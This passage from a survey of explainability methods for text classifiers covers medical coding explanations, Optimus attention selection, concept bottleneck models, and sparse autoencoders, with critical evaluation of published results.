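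Li and colleagues tried to avoid the second model by training a single model on Gemini's passages to find evidence and label each passage with a code. Its codes come from the passages it marks, so there is no separate decision to explain. On the 50 most common codes, it matched whole marked passages better than Gemini did (an F1 of 26.5% against 18.2%), but it scored lower than PLM-ICD on the codes themselves (a macro-F1 of 53.5% against 61.1%).

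### Choosing an attention reading for each label

Optimus, a method by Mylonas and colleagues, can replace label-wise attention. It chooses among combinations of attention heads and layers. It can average or multiply the heads, or pick one of them, and do the same with the layers. It then has four ways to reduce the resulting matrix to one score per token. For BERT-base this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible explanations. One version of Optimus picks the best explanation for each text, and another, Optimus Label, picks the best for each predicted label.

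To compare them, the method replaces every token in turn with the unknown-word token and records the fall in the label's probability, $\Delta_i$. If all attention scores are positive, as they normally are, and $r_i$ is the token's rank among the $S$ tokens of the text, the measure is

$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{\Delta_i}{r_i}$$

RFT stands for ranked faithful truthfulness. In "not bad", the falls were 0.7 and 0.4, so ranking "not" first gives (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45 and ranking "bad" first gives 0.375. These are the results for BERT on three multi-label datasets:

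| Dataset and measure | Usual attention | Optimus, per text | Optimus, per label | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments, 8 labels: RFT | 0.422 | 0.543 | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.515 |
| Cancer abstracts, 10 labels: RFT | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.417 | 0.114 | 0.307 |
| Writing style, 6 labels: RFT | 0.226 | 0.408 | 0.429 | 0.356 | 0.151 |
| Cancer abstracts: agreement with people | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.547 | 0.367 | 0.646 |
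| Writing style: agreement with people | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.454 | 0.506 | 0.366 |

Choosing the explanation separately for each label raised RFT every time. This was bound to happen, because Optimus chooses the explanation with the highest RFT, the same metric the table reports. Agreement with human rationales, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, is an independent check. By that measure, Optimus Label did not beat the usual attention on the cancer abstracts, and the best method was different in each case.

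The search also seems unnecessary. Leaving out one token at a time gives scores with the highest possible RFT, since they put the largest falls first, and calculating RFT already requires those runs. Optimus therefore searches for the attention pattern that best imitates an explanation it has already computed. The search may still be useful for finding a good combination once and reusing it, as a third version does. That version took 0.01 seconds per cancer abstract, compared with 5 seconds for a full search and 135 for LIME. However, it no longer chooses separately for each label. Even with separate choices, many of the 8,922 codes would have to share an explanation, because there are only 784 candidates.

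### Rules for groups of labels

All the methods so far explain labels one at a time. Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, look for words that go with several labels together. Formal concept analysis is a mathematical technique from the 1980s that finds every group of objects sharing the same set of properties. Here the objects are texts and each property is a pair of a word and a predicted label. The paper's example has six texts, shown here with invented words in place of its symbols:

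| Text | Words present | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | engine, smoke | mechanical, fire |
| 2 | engine | mechanical |
| 3 | engine, delay | mechanical |
| 4 | delay | schedule |
| 5 | engine, smoke, delay | mechanical, fire |
| 6 | engine, smoke | mechanical, fire |

Texts 1, 5 and 6 form one concept because all three contain the words "engine" and "smoke" and have the labels "mechanical" and "fire". After removing redundant concepts, the method derives a *decisive attribute set* for each label, which the paper defines as the smallest set of words that leads to the label regardless of the other words. The set for "fire" is "engine" and "smoke", and the set for "schedule" is "delay".

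The second rule is wrong in the paper's own example, where texts 3 and 5 contain "delay" but do not get the label "schedule". The method misses this because its table lists only labels that the classifier assigned, so it doesn't record when a word occurs without the label. Radja and colleagues report high fidelity on Stack Overflow questions, Yelp reviews and aviation safety reports, but such rules need to be checked against texts without the label.

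The concepts show which labels occur together and with which words, which an attribution for a single label does not. They cannot show that one label led to another, because the two systems for diabetes and kidney disease assign the same codes to every note and so would produce the same table and the same concepts. The table's size is also a limit, since with 8,922 codes and the 51,917 words in the vocabulary of Mullenbach and colleagues, it would have 463 million columns.

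### Measures for sets of labels

Researchers can use comprehensiveness, sufficiency and overlap with human rationales for many labels if they score each label separately and then combine the results. As with F1, they can pool all cases or average over the labels. They must also decide whether to include labels that the classifier missed, as Beckh and colleagues did, or only those it assigned.

Scoring each label separately misses effects on other labels. In the chain for diabetes and kidney disease, deleting "metformin" removes the diabetes code and lowers the probability of kidney disease from 0.9 to 0.4. Comprehensiveness for diabetes counts only the first change. Li and colleagues measured the fall in precision among the top eight codes. This measure covers several labels at once, but it compares the predictions with the correct codes instead of the classifier's original output, so the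 score would stay the same if the classifier replaced one wrong code with another. None of these coding studies measures whether an explanation correctly separates the evidence for one code from the influence of another, and there is no accepted way to do so.

Fidelity and simulatability are hard to measure when most labels are absent. For an average summary, someone who predicted that the system would assign none of the 8,922 codes would be correct for 99.8% of them. Plain accuracy is therefore useless, and a person can't reasonably make thousands of predictions per document. Researchers could ask about only a handful of codes, but the result would depend on which ones they chose. For example, two kinds of pneumonia may be hard to distinguish even with an explanation, while pneumonia and a broken leg are easy to tell apart without one.

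There is no standard multi-label test of usefulness either. Bansal and colleagues' participants made one decision per text, choosing between two answers they could see. A coder has to accept or reject each suggested code and also notice any that are missing. Highlights for the suggested codes may speed up reviewing them, but they don't help the coder find missing codes, and could make the coder overlook more of them if the coder stops reading the rest of the record.

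## Classifiers built to be interpretable, and features read from inside a model

Li and colleagues built a coding system that takes its codes from the passages it marks, so it needs no separate explanation, but it was less accurate than PLM-ICD. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that such a loss of accuracy is often avoidable, and that people should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them.

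### Rudin's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box.
2. An interpretable model with similar accuracy often exists.
3. When the stakes are high, a flawed or misunderstood model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.

If all three hold, organizations should use the interpretable model wherever there is one.

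Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equal to it, so people could use the explanation and discard the original. This works against explanations that model the classifier's behaviour on every input, but it doesn't rule out true statements about part of that behaviour. For example, "Without 'awful', this review would have counted as positive" is exactly right about the restaurant classifier and much shorter than a full description of it. Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much. In one example, the heat map showing why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one showing why it might contain a flute.

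The main example for the second premise is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the best short list of rules.

Rudin limits this premise mainly to structured data with meaningful features. The number of earlier offences is meaningful by itself, unlike the word "not", which means little without the words around it. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

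The third premise leads to a possible rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both require comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of model, and for text the result is not obvious. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote in 2026 that interpretable models are preferable when feasible, but that LLMs and many other modern models have no known form that is interpretable by design.

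### Linear models and short rules on clinical notes

*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) compares models that predict from admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. BigBird, a transformer for long texts, reached an area under the ROC curve of 83.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 81.1%, only 2.5 points lower.

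Shorter models did much worse. A set of 50 rules, each based on how prominent one word or phrase is in the note, reached 73.5%. An algorithm that searches for the best possible decision tree ran out of time after an hour and returned a tree that scored 51.0%. CORELS, the algorithm that produced Rudin's three rules, could not finish because the notes contain too many different words. Rudin's premise therefore nearly holds here for a model with one readable weight per word, but not for a model short enough to understand as a whole.

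Naylor and colleagues also used the logistic regression to check post-hoc explanations against each word's actual contribution to the model's prediction. For one note, SHAP's list of the most important words matched the true list almost exactly, while LIME's list shared only two words with it. SHAP's success was expected because Shapley values in a linear model follow directly from the weights, so it is little evidence about transformers.

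### Predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a text on a set of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

For a restaurant review, $c$ might contain scores for the food, the service and the price. If $f$ is a logistic regression, a reader can see how much each concept counts, correct a wrong score and watch the label change. Early models needed people to annotate every concept in the training data, but newer ones often use an LLM instead.

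In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) scored posts on adjectives that social scientists had chosen, such as "insulting" and "sarcastic". They asked the LLM Llama 3.1 whether each adjective described each post, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Their own bottleneck model, which feeds the adjective scores into a small neural network, is the one in the table. The table gives macro-F1.

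| Dataset and labels | Logistic regression on words | Logistic regression on adjectives | Bottleneck model | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval: offensive or not | 0.586 | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| ELF22: open or covert trolling | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS: hate, counter-hate or neutral | 0.413 | 0.577 | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| CONAN: seven kinds of reply to hate speech | 0.322 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.746 |
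| TSNH: counter speech or not | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.514 | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.713 |

The paper's claim of transparency "without any trade-off in performance" is too strong, since the fine-tuned transformer scores 2.8 points higher on average and 11.6 points higher on CONAN. But using the adjectives as features closes most of the gap between a linear model on words and the transformer. Logistic regression on the adjectives is easier to read than the bottleneck model, whose network has about 76,000 parameters, and scores only 1.5 points lower.

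Concepts can also come from inside the transformer. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached small modules to a transformer's layers. Each module reduces the layer's vectors to a short list of activations, and the classifier predicts only from these lists. Penalties during training discourage activations that duplicate each other. No one chooses the concepts beforehand, and LLMs name them after training. These are the macro-F1 scores:

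| Dataset | Plain transformer | Concept model, trained as a whole | Concept modules added to a finished classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (one of four topics) | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| Toxic comments (six scored labels) | 0.594 | 0.579 | not reported |
| GoEmotions (fine-grained emotions) | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |

On news topics the drop in performance is negligible. It is largest on GoEmotions, where a text can have several labels, and it affects rare labels most. That is a bad sign for medical coding, where most codes are rare. The drop probably comes from forcing the prediction through a narrow channel, because a version with similar modules but without the concept penalties scored 0.451, no better than the concept model. Adding the modules to a classifier that had already learned the task recovered most of the lost performance.

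This improvement came from a change in design, which fits Barbiero and colleagues' view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact. But that classifier's concepts are whatever training produced, and keeping accuracy this way does not by itself make a model understandable.

### Whether anyone understands the concept scores

A reader knows what "insulting" means but not why Llama gave a post 0.8 for it. The score might come from an insult, a dialect or the mention of a minority, and the logistic regression would use it the same way in each case. The method therefore explains the label in terms of concept scores but leaves the scores unexplained, and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues state that it does not solve the LLM's lack of transparency.

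Concept scores are still useful because people can check them against the text. A moderator who sees that a post was classified as hate speech because it was "sexist" can reread the post and disagree. In one published example, the adjectives for a hateful comment included "sexist", but that word described the earlier post the comment was replying to.

The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added a definition of each adjective, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old ones on GermEval and 0.59 on TSNH. Yet macro-F1 on GermEval fell only from 0.781 to 0.778, so a classifier can perform about as well even when the scores meant to explain it change considerably. Telling the LLM to answer as a linguist or a content moderator changed the scores less, with average correlations of about 0.9.

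Even the choice of concepts is only weakly related to accuracy. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate a list of 321 adjectives. The list covered less than a quarter of the experts' list, even when synonyms counted as matches, but the resulting classifier scored 0.778 on GermEval. Two equally accurate systems could therefore give moderators quite different reasons.

In a user study, 15 colleagues of the researchers saw replies to hate speech, each with its predicted label and the five adjectives that had mattered most to the prediction. They rated 252 of the 600 adjectives relevant, 180 possibly relevant and 168 irrelevant. The share rated irrelevant was 13% for replies that present facts and 45% for replies that ask a question. The study did not include randomly chosen adjectives for comparison. It also measured plausibility, so an adjective rated irrelevant may still accurately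 reflect what the classifier used.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether their classifier relied on its concepts. On GoEmotions, setting the ten most supportive activations to zero lowered the label's probability by 0.28 on average, while zeroing ten random ones lowered it by 0.001. But in the version without concept penalties, zeroing the most supportive activations lowered it more, by 0.37. The test shows that the activations affect the prediction, which the architecture guarantees anyway, but it doesn't measure whether they mean anything to a person. Ranjbar and colleagues make a similar point.

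They also used the concepts to make the toxicity classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They kept the network fixed and learned how strongly each concept should count for each label, and a small correction to each label's bias. This reduced the average change in the logit when one group's name replaced another's from 0.45 to 0.24, and lowered the F1 on the main label from 0.708 to 0.698. The result is useful, but nobody had to read a concept to get it, because an optimizer set the strengths without using the concepts' names.

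### Sparse autoencoders

The other route leaves the classifier as it is and looks for readable features in its internal vectors. Concepts can share neurons, which is called superposition, so researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. This approach is known as dictionary learning.

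Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be the vector at one token, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into $m$ feature activations $f$, where $m$ is larger than $d$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column $h_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training needs no labels. It minimizes the average over many tokens of

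$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up all the activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much they cost.

To see how the penalty works, suppose a dictionary for two-entry vectors contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1) with an activation of 1 each, at a penalty of 0.2. It can also use (0.71, 0.71) alone with an activation of 1.41, at a penalty of 0.14. Training favours the single feature. It also lowers that activation to 1.36, because this saves 0.005 in penalty and adds only 0.0025 in error. (The directions need a fixed length, or the network could shrink its activations by lengthening them.) The reconstruction is therefore slightly wrong even when an exact one is available, and it can omit some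 of the information the classifier uses. The formula doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that directions which can rebuild many vectors at a low penalty will also be ones that people recognize.

To find out what a feature does, researchers subtract it from the vector, $\tilde{x} = x - f_i h_i$, and run the rest of the classifier again. The feature supports the codes whose probabilities fall most. Researchers can also raise a feature's activation and see which codes appear.

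### How features get names, and names get scores

A trained autoencoder returns numbered features without descriptions. In automatic interpretation, an LLM reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for a classifier that detects the phrase "living room". The LLM described one of the classifier's features as "mentions of living rooms" and another as relating to objects and materials in scientific experiments. A developer could reasonably suspect that the second feature's link to the phrase is a coincidence in the training data.

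A common way to score a feature's description is to give it to another LLM, without the feature's activations, and ask which texts should activate the feature. The score measures how well the LLM's guesses match the real activations. This is a simulatability test for a single feature, with an LLM in place of the person. If a feature responds to living rooms and, more weakly, to tax law, a description that mentions only living rooms could still score well if the test texts are mostly those that activate the feature most strongly.

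An intruder test checks whether the feature has a recognizable theme. The judge sees four tokens that strongly activate the feature, each in context, and one random token, and must pick out the random one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ranjbar and colleagues used a third procedure to name their concepts. Two LLMs proposed names, a third LLM chose between them, and separate audits checked a sample of the names against the evidence. They warn that a name can sound convincing even when the evidence for it is weak.

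### Features behind medical codes

Wu and colleagues trained autoencoders on the token vectors of PLM-ICD, whose label-wise attention often highlights words with no medical meaning, such as "and" for the code for postoperative wound infection. When they decomposed the vector at "and", they found a feature related to wounds that fail to heal. This supports Edin and colleagues' suspicion that such tokens can carry information about a nearby diagnosis.

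To test this more widely, they took stop words (very common words like "and") that attention had highlighted for a code. They then checked whether that code was among the ten codes most closely tied to any of the word's strongest features. This was true for 91% of the stop words, compared with 61% when they treated each neuron as a feature and 37% when they used random directions. The comparison may favour the autoencoder, which had about eight times as many features as these alternatives and so more chances to include the right code.

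Removing features was hardly more precise than removing whole tokens. Removing the features of the highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the top code by 0.837 and changed the probabilities of all other codes by a total of 2.57. Removing the tokens entirely gave 0.834 and 2.64.

The features were also not much easier for people to recognize. A physician and a medical trainee did the intruder test on 100 samples per method. They succeeded 49% of the time with the standard autoencoder, 56% with a variant called SPINE, and 44% with random directions. With so few samples, these differences could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues add that the features are coarser than the codes, since there were fewer features that could switch on a code than there were codes. A feature for infected wounds may help a developer understand a strange highlight, but a coder can't learn from it why the system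 chose one wound code over a similar one.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

If autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors. On 113 yes/no classification datasets, they trained one kind of probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They compared it with probes that used the original vectors of the same LLM, Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

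They tested whether a practitioner would gain from adding autoencoder probes to the available methods. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and measured it on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and adding the option slightly lowered average performance. They expected the features to help more in difficult conditions, but found no consistent gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the original vectors also did better than the autoencoder probes with wrong labels, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

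Other researchers have reported better results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, attributes the conflict to differences in set-up, including which tokens supplied the features and how strong the competing method was. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments, autoencoder probes seemed to gain from combining features across all tokens, but the advantage shrank once the ordinary probe could also use all tokens. The survey warns against explaining every difference between the studies this way.

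Equal accuracy could still be a success if the features made the classifier easier to read. *AnyBottle* (2026) trained small models to imitate a classifier using as few autoencoder features as possible. On AG News, about 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on all 31,477. Their descriptions also scored higher on average, 0.469 against 0.327 for the full set. But using fewer features did not always make them clearer. When the method imitated a weaker classifier built on another LLM, it needed only 30 features, but their average description score was 0.094, lower than the 0.157 for that LLM's full dictionary.

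### Molnar's verdict and the replies to it

Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs internally. Much interpretability research has gone into this area. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that 31% concerned concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, and 18% concerned attribution, with some overlap between the first two. Molnar writes in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that, apart from "some initial sparks", mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", especially for users of language models.

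People who use a commercial LLM through its interface cannot see the internal vectors that an autoencoder needs. Even with access to those vectors, someone coding text gets features that are broader than the codes.

Researchers who work on model internals can reply that helping users was not their main aim. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They criticize methods presented as useful to stakeholders, but exempt research whose primary goal is a scientific understanding of deep learning. The reply answers the charge of failure only for researchers who don't promise to help users. Wu and colleagues do promise this, since they present their method as a way to earn patients' trust.

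A better reply is to cite results that helped developers. Kantamneni and colleagues list three from 2024. One study used autoencoder features to identify and remove bias from classifiers, another found undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and a third outperformed other methods at stopping an LLM from producing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce. The bias study is the most relevant to text classification, because inspecting features may reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

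Yet each of these studies examined a single example, and their baselines varied in quality. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using autoencoders to find spurious correlations and errors in datasets. The features worked, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. The researchers do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

### Stand-ins for human understanding

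Both approaches still raise the question of how to measure interpretability. Sparsity, the accuracy of concept scores and the scores of feature descriptions are all function-level measures. Studies with people should back them up, but such studies are mostly missing here. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' participants judged whether adjectives were relevant, but did not have to predict what the classifier would do with a new post. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that autoencoders also lack a ground truth, because nobody knows which concepts an LLM uses.

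Wu and colleagues' results show how automatic stand-ins for human judgment can mislead. They scored two autoencoders on how similar each feature's top tokens were in meaning, using an automatic measure, and on an intruder test with an LLM as the judge. The standard autoencoder did slightly better than SPINE on both, with 46% against 44% on the intruder test. When the two medical experts took that test, SPINE did better, with 56% against 49%. The gaps are small enough to be noise, but a researcher who relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the autoencoder whose features the experts found harder to recognize.
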